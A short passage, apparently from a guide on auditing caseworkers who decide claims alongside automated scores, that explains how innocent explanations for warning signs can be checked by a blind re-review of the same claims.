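Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A caseworker may read several files before entering her decisions together, and someone with easy claims may have nothing to override. The auditor can check by giving that caseworker's recent claims to a colleague who has not seen the scores and comparing the two sets of decisions.
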